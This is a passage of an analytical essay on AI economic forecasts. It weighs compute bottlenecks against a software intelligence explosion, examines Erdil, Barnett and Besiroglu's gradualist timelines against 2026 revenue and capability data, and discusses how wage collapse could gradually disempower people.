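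The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, σ. Suppose the two have equal weight:

$$F=\left(\tfrac12 K^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}+\tfrac12 L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right)^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is research compute and *L* is research labour, and all three start at 1. If *K* stays fixed and *L* grows without limit, the term with *L* disappears when σ is below 1. What remains is a maximum of

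$$F_{\max}=2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

The essay uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, even an infinite number of AI researchers would increase research effort only about fivefold without more chips. At 0.9 the limit is about a hundred times as high, so a modest error in the elasticity can change the conclusion.

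Erdil and Barnett say that an elasticity of 0.7 would stop a runaway loop before software became ten times as efficient. In this example, that holds if *r* is 1. A sudden hundredfold increase in research labour makes progress 3.7 times as fast, but progress returns to its original speed once software efficiency has risen a little over fourfold. If *r* is 2, progress stays above its original speed until software is about 21 times as efficient. Their claim therefore holds only if returns to research are fairly low and the elasticity is also low.

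The loop can also fade even when research effort has no upper limit. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) give compute about two-thirds of the weight and set the elasticity at 1. A hundredfold increase in labour then raises research effort only 4.6-fold. The same weighting cuts the effective returns to research to about a third of their original value, so even the estimate of 1.89 for language models falls to 0.63, well below the level that would sustain the loop.

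### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

These calculations assume that better software produces more AI researchers but doesn't help with experiments. Yet if a new training method halves the compute needed for each experiment, a company can run twice as many on the same chips. Labour and experiments then double together, and so does research effort, whatever the elasticity. The upper limit disappears and only *r* matters again. For anyone who expects a software-only intelligence explosion, this is probably the best answer to Erdil and Barnett. Forethought, a research organisation, published a direct reply to their use of the 0.7 figure, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

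The answer works only if small experiments are good enough. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) consider the possibility that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the company's biggest training run. Better software improves small runs and the biggest one equally, so a company that uses as much compute for research as for its largest model can run one experiment of that size both before and after the improvement. Researchers would need more chips or better ways to predict the results of large runs from small ones.

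A company could instead make smaller models extremely cheap, build up a huge AI workforce and then set it to work on larger models. Erdil doubts that discoveries from small models would carry over so easily, because many important software improvements seem to help only at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* discusses supporting research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that efficiency in the main stage of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

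This may be partly because AI companies expected to have far more chips every year, so they had little reason to search for methods that worked best on a fixed number. If chips became scarce, they might find such methods.

The number of chips is unlikely to stay fixed, because better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. AI could also speed up chip design. Erdil and Barnett don't dispute this, but they say that making many more chips would require AI to work throughout the semiconductor industry and probably in the industries that supply it. A software feedback loop that depended on more chips would therefore turn into the broad automation they expect.

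### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity directly, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that time. The more companies respond to such a change by increasing the compute they use per employee, the more easily compute must substitute for labour.

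Using raw compute, Whitfill and Wu estimate that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which would put no limit on research effort. When they count experiments near the size of the largest models instead, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without more large experiments.

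The two results differ because the largest models grew so quickly. A company might have had far more compute per employee than a few years earlier, but each large experiment also used far more of it. By the first measure, companies were replacing labour with cheap compute, but by the second, they were spending more and more on experiments they couldn't do without.

Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments and other work (cited by Cunningham and colleagues), so the assumed ratio could be wrong by a factor of more than 20. Whitfill and Wu warn that their second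 estimate would be especially unreliable if the ratio had changed over time, because their method effectively treats the number of large experiments as constant.

The two estimates leave the most important number in the dispute almost completely uncertain. Erdil and Barnett's estimate of 0.7 lies between them, but it comes from factories, and an AI company may be very different. It illustrates how a bottleneck could stop the loop, but I would not treat it as evidence that one will.

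### AI research in 2026

The essay's other reason for doubting a software explosion was that programmers had automated parts of research for decades without much effect on scientific progress. That was a fair description of the past, but AI companies now report using AI much more in their own work. Most of the evidence in the table comes from the companies, as summarised by Cunningham and colleagues.

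| Measure | Reported result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their productivity gain from AI | About fourfold | People may overestimate the gain |
| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | About eightfold from 2024 to mid-2026 | More code is not the same as more progress |
| AI research decisions where Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, compared with 50% for 2025 models | Choosing well is only part of research |
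| Share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding AI | Up 100-fold in six months | The starting share may have been tiny |
| Technical workers' estimates in a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI | 1.4- to twofold productivity gain | Also self-reported |

Anthropic has also tried to measure how far AI has automated its model development. According to Tadepalli, its researchers divided the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how automated each one was. Outsiders can't check those ratings because the company published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or their individual scores.

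The results in the table weaken the claim that AI research will be automated no sooner than other remote work, but they don't show that AI has started a runaway loop. Cunningham and colleagues estimated what such a loop would require, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Software has to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise a model's score by one point. If doubling research effort roughly doubles efficiency in the long run, each extra point must make research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating on its own.

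The best Claude model they considered scored 16 points higher than one from February 2025, when AI coding tools had no clear benefit. Taking Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain at face value, they calculated that productivity rose about 9% per point, too little to sustain the loop. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's range, would mean only about 4% per point. An increase of 15% per point would require productivity to rise more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

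However, an average over that period could hide a recent change. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the gain would be 19% per point, above the threshold. The writers think the effect is probably rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. On the other hand, employees' productivity is only part of research effort, and faster coding does little for a project waiting for chips. The calculation reasonably suggests that the loop was not yet strong enough, but it is too rough to show how close it was.

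AI could also speed up some parts of its development without speeding up the rest. Suppose two steps in training each use half the compute, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. Even if that step no longer needs any compute, training still needs half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect temporary speedups like this, especially in work where AI can quickly check its own results. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without a similar gain in other valuable work. In that case, Erdil and Barnett could still be right about where most of the economic growth comes from, even if they are wrong about which work AI speeds up first.

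### Erdil's estimate for a software explosion

In April 2025, Erdil gave roughly a 10% chance that AI software would improve ten times as fast as before for at least a few months in the following decade, while the world's compute no more than doubled. He called his arguments against this "not very strong", and thought a software-only intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not if those arguments failed. These estimates imply that he gave them about a 20% chance of failing.

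The limit on compute is less strict than it sounds, because the world's AI computing capacity now doubles about every seven months. The tenfold speed-up is harder to achieve. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.7 and fixed compute, even unlimited AI researchers could speed up progress at most about fivefold. A tenfold speed-up requires an elasticity of at least 0.77, or experiments that use less compute.

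A software explosion happens in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which might seem to contradict Erdil. An explosion requires AI to take over research tasks fast enough, which happens in 85% of the simulations, and the compute needed to run AI researchers to fall fast enough, which happens in only 56%. Tadepalli measures progress on the first condition by the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete. This measure is encouraging for people who expect early automation, but it may miss the messiness that worries Erdil.

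The simulations also leave out the compute needed for experiments, which is Erdil's main objection. Their 49% is therefore more comparable to his estimate for a world in which that objection fails, which is almost the same. If experiments cut the returns to research to a third, as Ho and Whitfill calculate, Tadepalli's central value for the second condition falls from 1.07 to 0.36. Even the top of the 95% range falls from 2.52 to 0.84, which is too low for an explosion. Tadepalli also warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on how the inputs were chosen.

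The evidence from 2026 is therefore a reason to raise Erdil's estimate, but not to abandon it. AI has taken on research work faster than one would expect from his argument about messy jobs, but his argument about experiments is about as strong as before. If the chance that his objections fail has doubled to 40%, the chance of a tenfold speed-up is about 20% by his reasoning. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues report that in August 2025 the median expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with a strong record of predicting events) gave 8%.

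AI companies could narrow this range by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would work with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both.

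## How slowly AI is expected to spread, and the record so far

If AI can't improve itself very quickly on a fixed number of chips, its effects will arrive only as fast as companies can build computing power, collect useful data and put AI to work. In April 2025, Erdil estimated that AI was about 20 years away from being able to do everything people do at a computer for pay, which he calls full automation of remote work. He gave it about a 30% chance within ten years. He wrote that most people would consider this forecast aggressive, but most people in AI expected faster progress. Amodei thought AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" in two or three years.

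Besiroglu told Patel that he would take about five years, or 20%, off Erdil's date of 2045. Barnett expects large effects even sooner. But he called himself more conservative than Amodei in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a recorded debate with Erdil. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, a third-party account of the debate, Barnett expected American growth to pass 5% a year between 2035 and 2040, and Erdil expected this between 2055 and 2060.

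Erdil's two dates are hard to reconcile. Jobs that people can do from home account for about 46% of American wages. In the simple model of bottlenecks described earlier, automating 46% of tasks raises output by about 85% if displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. This holds even if no task can substitute for another. Spread over 20 years, that gain adds about 3 percentage points to ordinary annual growth of 2%, so growth should reach 5% by about 2045. Growth would take longer to reach that rate if displaced workers such as accountants were slow to become builders or nurses, which is quite likely.

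### Extending Nvidia's revenue

Nobody has a test that measures how close AI is to doing all remote work, so Erdil had to choose a trend to extend. He chose Nvidia's revenue because the company publishes quarterly accounts and sells chips to technology companies as well as AI laboratories. Labour's share of the American economy has changed so little that extending its trend would put the date for automating all remote work a century or more away.

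Erdil's target is the total wages paid for remote work. American workers receive about 60% of national output, and 46% of that is about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives about $30 trillion, which he lowers to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer office jobs. Customers spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion requires a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings. At one doubling a year, that would take about as long as Erdil's own result of seven to eight years.

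Erdil expects growth to slow down. Since early 2023, Nvidia's annualised revenue had risen by about $20 billion every quarter, and at that pace it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion, which he considers far too pessimistic. But he cites internet companies as an example of growth slowing. Their combined revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, from less than $1 billion to $800 billion, and has doubled at most twice since 2000, after inflation.

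He therefore prefers a path on which the growth rate falls by about 30% every time revenue doubles. He argues that the exact figure doesn't matter much, because allowing for any slowdown means waiting several decades. The table tests this claim, starting at $100 billion and assuming that the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Years to reach $20 trillion |
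|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 18 |
| 30% | 34 |
| 50% (a constant yearly increase) | About 200 |

The forecast depends heavily on how much the growth rate falls with each doubling. A 10% fall delays full automation by only three years, while a 30% fall gives a date well beyond Erdil's median. To get 20 years, the rate would have to fall by a little over 20% per doubling, or the first doubling would have to take about seven months. The slowdown is a judgement about how long the AI boom will last, and it accounts for most of the difference between Erdil and people with much shorter timelines.

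Wages are also an odd benchmark for a chip company's sales, because AI that did all remote work at a tenth of the present cost might never earn close to $20 trillion from it. But investors who expect full automation may buy enormous numbers of chips years before it happens, as they do in GATE.

### Comparing chips with brains

Erdil also estimates when the world will have enough computing power for AI to do the work. If chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, a dollar will buy about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations in 20 years. Spending $10 trillion a year would then buy 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations a year, or about 10<sup>26</sup> a second. That is roughly ten times the capacity of all human brains, which is about 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations a second, assuming 8 billion people and 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second per brain. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips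 could do only about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, equivalent to about 4 million brains.

Erdil sets a high bar by comparing AI's computing power with that of all human brains, though he argues that AI will at first need at least as much as the brains of the people who now do remote work. If half a billion people did remote work, their brains would perform 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second, one two-hundredth of the computing power he expects the world to have in 2045. If AI computing capacity kept doubling every seven months, as it has recently, it would match those workers' brains in early 2029 and all human brains in 2031.

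Capacity can't keep growing that fast for long unless spending also grows very quickly, and $10 trillion a year is 100 times what Nvidia's customers spent in 2024. Still, the calculation is compatible with almost any date from the late 2020s to the 2040s. It gives an idea of when hardware would stop being an obstacle, but software that works as efficiently as a brain might come earlier or later.

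### Moravec's paradox and the cost of ordinary work

Erdil assumes that AI will need as much computing power as a brain, even though a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. His reason is Moravec's paradox, which he applies to office work as well as to robots. Besiroglu explained the paradox to Patel in terms of evolution. Animals have been seeing, moving and pursuing goals for hundreds of millions of years, so natural selection has made brains very efficient at these tasks. Advanced language is perhaps 100,000 years old, and chess and algebra are much newer. Brains are bad at these recent skills, so machines can easily surpass them.

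AI's advantage should therefore shrink as it moves on to work that people do well. Erdil estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and about 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at the online research done by OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI agent. Agents also use a lot of computing power because they generate long chains of reasoning before each action. Erdil expects the first systems able to do all remote work to need at least as much computing power as a human brain and to be not much faster than a person.

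He supports this with AI revenue per chip. In early 2025 it was about $10,000 a year for computing power equal to one H100, close to average world income per person. It had not grown since ChatGPT came out, although the models had improved enormously. But revenue is a poor measure of a chip's usefulness. When AI companies compete, prices tend to fall towards the cost of running the models and customers keep most of the benefit, so a model could become ten times as useful without earning its owner any more.

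Companies might also avoid the expensive tasks for a while. With a limited supply of chips, they could use AI only in the few kinds of work where extra speed or intelligence is worth most, and leave the rest to people. AI could then have large effects well before it matches people at everything.

Moravec's paradox also makes Erdil and Besiroglu sceptical of impressive demonstrations. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but an AI that wins them may lack the other skills an engineer needs. Patel offered a counterexample, Anthropic's Claude playing an old Pokémon game without special training. Erdil replied that Claude could probably explain how to get through a cave called Mount Moon, but still got stuck there for 48 hours. He expected AI to be able to book flights by the end of 2025, but didn't think this would matter much, since even travel agents spend little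 of their time booking them.

Besiroglu tried to count the major abilities AI still lacked. Over the previous decade, AI had learned to play complex games, use language and reason abstractly, gaining one major ability about every three years and with every thousandfold increase in computing power. He suggested that it might also need to stay coherent over long tasks, act independently, and understand images and other media as people do. At the same pace, gaining these three would take nine years and a billionfold increase in computing power. He thought the world could manage only another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase before chips, power stations and factories took a sizeable share of its economic output.

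This count depends heavily on what qualifies as a major ability. Patel objected that reasoning had needed only a little extra training once language models existed, so independent action might need just as little. Besiroglu replied that reasoning looks easy only in hindsight, because it relied on years of work on data, hardware and efficient models.

### A slow start and a fast finish

People who hold the gradualist-transformative view expect a long period of gradual change followed by very fast growth. Besiroglu compares talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but farming, transport, finance, law and cities all had to change as well. Erdil expects growth to accelerate sharply once AI has caused similar changes across the economy.

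Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a widely used test in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the normal rate. So a "slow" takeoff can be faster than any growth in economic history, but it gives people a few years of obvious warning.

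The simplified version of GATE described earlier passes Christiano's test if all displaced workers find new tasks. In that case, output doubles between 2031 and 2035, before the first one-year doubling around 2039. Steady growth of 30% a year also passes, because output doubles every 2.6 years and never in one year. But AI could spread slowly for 20 years and still fail the test if growth stayed at 3% until the last bottleneck disappeared and then jumped to 100%. Output would then double in one year without first doubling over four years.

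### Revenue since the forecast

Nvidia's revenue growth has not slowed in the way Erdil expected. In the quarter to late July 2026, revenue reached $96.2 billion, 106% more than a year earlier, as Fortune (August 2026) reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*. Data centres accounted for $89 billion of this, or $356 billion annualised. Over the past year, annualised revenue rose by about $50 billion a quarter, compared with $20 billion a quarter in the trend Erdil had described.

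The level of revenue doesn't yet show whether growth is on the fast path or the slow one. Starting from $100 billion in mid-2024, data-centre revenue would now be $400 billion if it had doubled every year, and about $325 billion if growth had slowed by 30% after the first doubling. Actual revenue is between the two. The growth rate is more informative, because revenue would have risen by only about 62% in the past year on the slow path, compared with 100% on the fast one. By mid-2027, the gap in revenue should be obvious, with $800 billion on the fast path and about $490 billion on the slow one.

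Erdil gave full automation within ten years a 30% chance because revenue growth might not slow. If growth of about 100% in the past year was twice as likely on the fast path as on the slow one, that chance should rise to about 46%. Internet companies had ten such strong years, so one is not enough to settle the matter.

Sales by the AI laboratories have grown even faster, though the latest figures are less reliable. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024 (Sherwood News, 2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). The Business Times later reported a figure of more than $40 billion (August 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Six weeks after that, Axios reported nearly $70 billion, citing unnamed sources (September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue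 nears $70B*), but OpenAI has not confirmed this. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, citing a single source (August 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

Even if the highest figures are right, the two companies together earn about $135 billion a year, or 0.7% of Erdil's $20 trillion. At one doubling a year, they would reach it in just over seven years. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, a 2026 forum post, argues that very long timelines now require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that anyone who predicts this has the burden of proof. It also argues that revenue is better evidence than investment, because revenue comes from people who use AI and can judge whether it helps them. The argument is a fair challenge to a forecast of 50 years, but a weaker one to a forecast of 20, which requires growth to slow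 only moderately.

### Adoption and finished products

AI use has spread through ordinary companies much more slowly than AI developers' revenue has grown. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI, and the share that said yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). At that rate, six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in just under five years and 90% in about eleven. The question doesn't measure how much work AI does, so a firm that uses a chatbot to write an occasional advertisement counts the same as one that has automated its accounts.

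Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

Software is the best place to look for early gains, because AI is good at coding and programmers have adopted it quickly. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Writing code was evidently not the main constraint on finished products, since someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

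These results fit the gradualist account well, but they also fit the normal-technology thesis, which predicts the same delay between developing a capable model and seeing the economy change. The two views differ over what happens when AI can also do the deciding, testing and selling, and today's figures provide little evidence about that.

Progress on individual tasks also looks gradual, though fairly fast. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers of AI's work on over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI mostly improves steadily at nearly all tasks rather than suddenly mastering whole groups of them. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI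 will complete most text-based tasks with 88 to 97% success by 2030.

That is 15 years before Erdil's date, but the standard is only "minimally sufficient quality", and a job is more than a list of separate tasks. If a project has 20 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, an AI that gets each step right 88% of the time finishes about 8% of its projects, and at 97% it finishes about 54%. It will do better if it can notice and correct its mistakes. More broadly, Epoch AI's article about rebuilding GATE calls it "fundamentally flawed" to rely on test scores to predict when AI will do people's jobs. Its example is OpenAI's GDPval, a costly test that hundreds of experts helped build from realistic work tasks.

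There are some early signs of higher productivity. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw a productivity revival and had found a small group of "power users" who automate whole processes and finish weeks of work in hours. He cautioned that confirming a long-term trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Even a real revival would fall far short of explosive growth. If AI doubled American productivity growth from 2% to 4% a year, output per hour would take about 18 years to double.

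### The signs they named in advance

When Patel asked what would change his mind, Besiroglu named results he did not expect soon, such as OpenAI earning about $500 billion a year. He thought $100 billion was fairly likely and would not change his views much. Erdil added that people spend trillions on oil without expecting it to transform the economy. OpenAI's unconfirmed $70 billion is about a seventh of the $500 billion. It would reach $500 billion in mid-2029 with one doubling a year, or in late 2027 if it kept up the pace implied by the reports since the end of 2025.

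Besiroglu would also revise his views substantially if an AI could download any new game from Steam, an online games shop, and finish it without having seen anything about it in training. He chose this test because it combines vision, reasoning and long-term planning in an unfamiliar setting.

AI has moved a long way towards this. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small interactive games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The games are much smaller than most commercial ones, so the result does not meet Besiroglu's condition. But it is now much harder to argue that AI can't cope with unfamiliar games,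 as Erdil did when he told Patel that models seemed "very far" from playing a generic Steam game.

Erdil also asked whether a reasoning model had ever come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting, and said he had never seen one. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Some of the results may contain errors, and proving a theorem is different from inventing a useful concept, but the lack of original mathematics is no longer good evidence that the models are missing an ability.

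Erdil and Besiroglu can reply with Moravec's paradox, since mathematics is a recent human skill and they expect machines to excel at it. This reply is consistent with what they said in 2025. But if success at mathematics and coding never counts against their forecast, only success at ordinary work can, and that evidence would arrive last. The Steam game is a useful test because it would count against them earlier.

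### How the forecasts have changed

A month after Erdil's forecast, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *How to fully automate software engineering*, predicted that AI would soon write the vast majority of code without immediately eliminating most programming jobs. They pointed out that compilers now generate almost all machine code, and programmers moved on to other work. The prediction about code has come true at least at one leading company. Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026.

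Their essay also explains how AI could progress quickly in coding even if full automation comes late. To replace software engineers completely, an AI would have to plan products, deal with vague requests from customers and coordinate with other teams, which amounts to nearly everything a person can do at a computer. Software engineering could therefore be among the first office jobs AI starts to automate and among the last it automates fully.

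They think the main obstacle is data. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and learns from scores on its attempts. A program can easily check whether code passes its tests, but it is much harder to score how easy the code will be to maintain or whether the customer will like the product. The simulated workplaces used for training were also crude, and some lacked basic features such as message search. Erdil and his co-founders expect richer training environments to produce more general skills, much as more text did for language models. If so, progress could be faster than their count of missing abilities implies.

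Their company, Mechanize, has concentrated on this problem. In 2026 it described its current focus as automating software engineering, and gave no date for achieving that or for automating all work. In May it launched a test that gives an AI agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console, according to the Chinese news article *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (凤凰网, 2026). A project of that size is closer to real engineering than the short, self-contained problems that Erdil criticised in 2025.

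In August 2026, Business Insider reported that Google was negotiating a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, described the deal as a possible shortcut for Google to catch up in AI coding. Under the reported terms, Google would get non-exclusive use of the technology and hire some of the staff. Both companies declined to comment. The reported price suggests that AI companies will pay a lot for better coding agents, but it doesn't show that the same methods will work for every other job.

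Other forecasters have mostly moved towards earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount. They define this milestone as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Their next update moved the dates only slightly earlier. A company could reach this milestone while still needing many of its engineers, so it is much easier to reach than full automation of software engineering in Erdil's sense.

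Opinion on AI timelines changed suddenly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026) recalls preparing to explain why people's timelines were getting longer, but opinion reversed as he was finishing the research. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents and expected them to need another decade. Two months later, after trying new ones, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Wiblin still gives four reasons why timelines could be long.

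Progress has also sped up on a measure that Erdil discounted in 2025. METR estimates the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. Patel told Erdil that this length was doubling every seven months. Erdil objected that such tasks have clear goals and scores, unlike most of what people do at work. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In early 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that month-old forecasts already looked too low, and that on some software tasks agents seemed able to do more than a hundred hours' worth of human work. The faster doubling doesn't answer Erdil's objection, but it means that AI may reach the limits of clearly defined tasks, and be tested on messier ones, long before 2045.

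## How people could lose power gradually

Automating all work would take away most people's main source of income, whether it took ten years or fifty. Employers, governments and armies would also need people less. They now have to take some account of what people want because they can't function without them. Erdil, Besiroglu and Barnett expect both changes, and disagree with their critics mainly about whether people would be worse off.

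### Why pay could rise before it falls

While people still do tasks that limit the output of the rest of the economy, automating everything else makes their work more valuable. In the earlier example of AI taking over nine tasks in ten, the people doing the remaining task are the only scarce input and could receive most of the tenfold gain. Erdil told Patel that he expects wages to rise early on for this reason, then fall once AI can do the same work as a person.

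Wages could start to fall before AI can do everything. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and machines that can do as much as 900 workers, and it needs equal amounts of 100 different tasks. When machines can do 90 of the tasks, the 100 workers all work on the other ten. When machines can do 95, the last five tasks need only 50 people. The other 50 have to compete with machines, so wages fall to the price of hiring a machine for the same work. Building more machines would make workers scarce again and postpone the fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) plots a similar path, in which wages grow for a while and collapse shortly before full automation. Korinek also expects a sudden collapse, according to *The economics of transformative AI*, a summary of one of his talks.

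Barnett explained what happens after that in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). By AGI he means technology that can replace people in all work, including physical work. He starts with a standard equation for output and derives the wage, *w*, from it:

$$Y = A L^{a} K^{b}, \qquad w = a A L^{a-1} K^{b}$$

*Y* is output, *A* is productivity, *L* is labour and *K* is capital. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. Every AI worker counts as extra labour, and because *a* is less than 1, extra labour lowers wages unless productivity or capital also rises. Using Erdil's figures of 0.6 for *a* and 0.3 for *b*, ten times as much labour with the same capital would cut wages by 60%. Barnett thinks AI workers could multiply much faster than railways or factories. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 example of 30% growth without new technology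 implies that wages would fall even further, by about 70%.

Wages would hold up better if capital grew as fast as AI labour. Only the scarcity of inputs that investment can't increase, such as land, would then lower them. With the same figures, a tenfold increase in both labour and capital lowers wages by about 21%, and a thousandfold increase halves them. Barnett expects better technology to offset that for many years, but technology can't improve forever. He calculates that growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10<sup>129</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

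When progress stops, adding AI workers lowers wages. Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below subsistence because starvation reduced the number of workers. AI workers don't need food, so starvation doesn't limit their number, and wages can fall to the cost of running an AI.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) describes a different limit. As computing power grows, a worker's wage approaches the value of what the computing power needed to replace that worker could produce elsewhere. That value could be well above subsistence. But growth then comes from adding computing power, so wages become a shrinking share of total income even if nobody's pay falls.

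People will always have a comparative advantage in something, as some economists reply, but this keeps their pay high only while AI time is scarce and expensive. Suppose an AI can write 1,000 reports or cook 100 meals in an hour, and a person can write one report or cook one meal. The person should cook, because the AI gives up ten reports for each meal it cooks, while the person gives up only one. But if an hour of AI time rents for $1, the AI can make a meal for a cent in labour, and nobody will pay the person more than a cent to cook one.

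Barnett gives a one-in-three chance that wages will fall below subsistence by 2045, and a two-in-three chance by 2125. The first estimate looks high, given that he expects technology to support wages for many years. If all-purpose AI had an even chance of arriving by 2045, wages would have to collapse within a few years in two-thirds of the cases where it arrived by then. His estimates allow for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer people, and managers who are slow to trust AI.

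### Getting richer while losing influence

Falling wages don't necessarily make people poorer. People now receive essentially all income. If the economy grew tenfold and their share fell to 20%, their total income would double. If their share fell to 5%, their total income would halve. In both cases they would command a much smaller part of the economy, so their relative power would fall.

People could live comfortably for a long time while losing power. If the economy grew by 30% a year and people's share of income shrank by a tenth each year, human income would still grow by 17% a year. After 20 years people would be about 23 times as rich, but their share of total income would have fallen from 100% to 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, and warn that prosperity could hide it.

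It could turn into what they call absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Land and energy go to whoever pays most, and a larger economy doesn't create more farmland. People with 12% of all income might have plenty of entertainment and medicine but be outbid for the land that grows their food.

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are much more optimistic. They accept that wages will probably collapse but expect investments and government payments to more than replace them. They compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens can retire at 50 with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. If American tax revenue grew tenfold along with the economy, they say, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year on average.

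The United States could afford this. Paying about 260 million adults $150,000 a year each would cost $39 trillion, around 15% of an economy ten times as large as today's, and rich countries already spend 15 to 35% of output on social programmes. But tax revenue would not grow tenfold by itself, because the tax system is designed around wages, according to the summary of Korinek's talk. Governments would have to tax AI companies or capital instead, and their owners would have a strong reason to resist.

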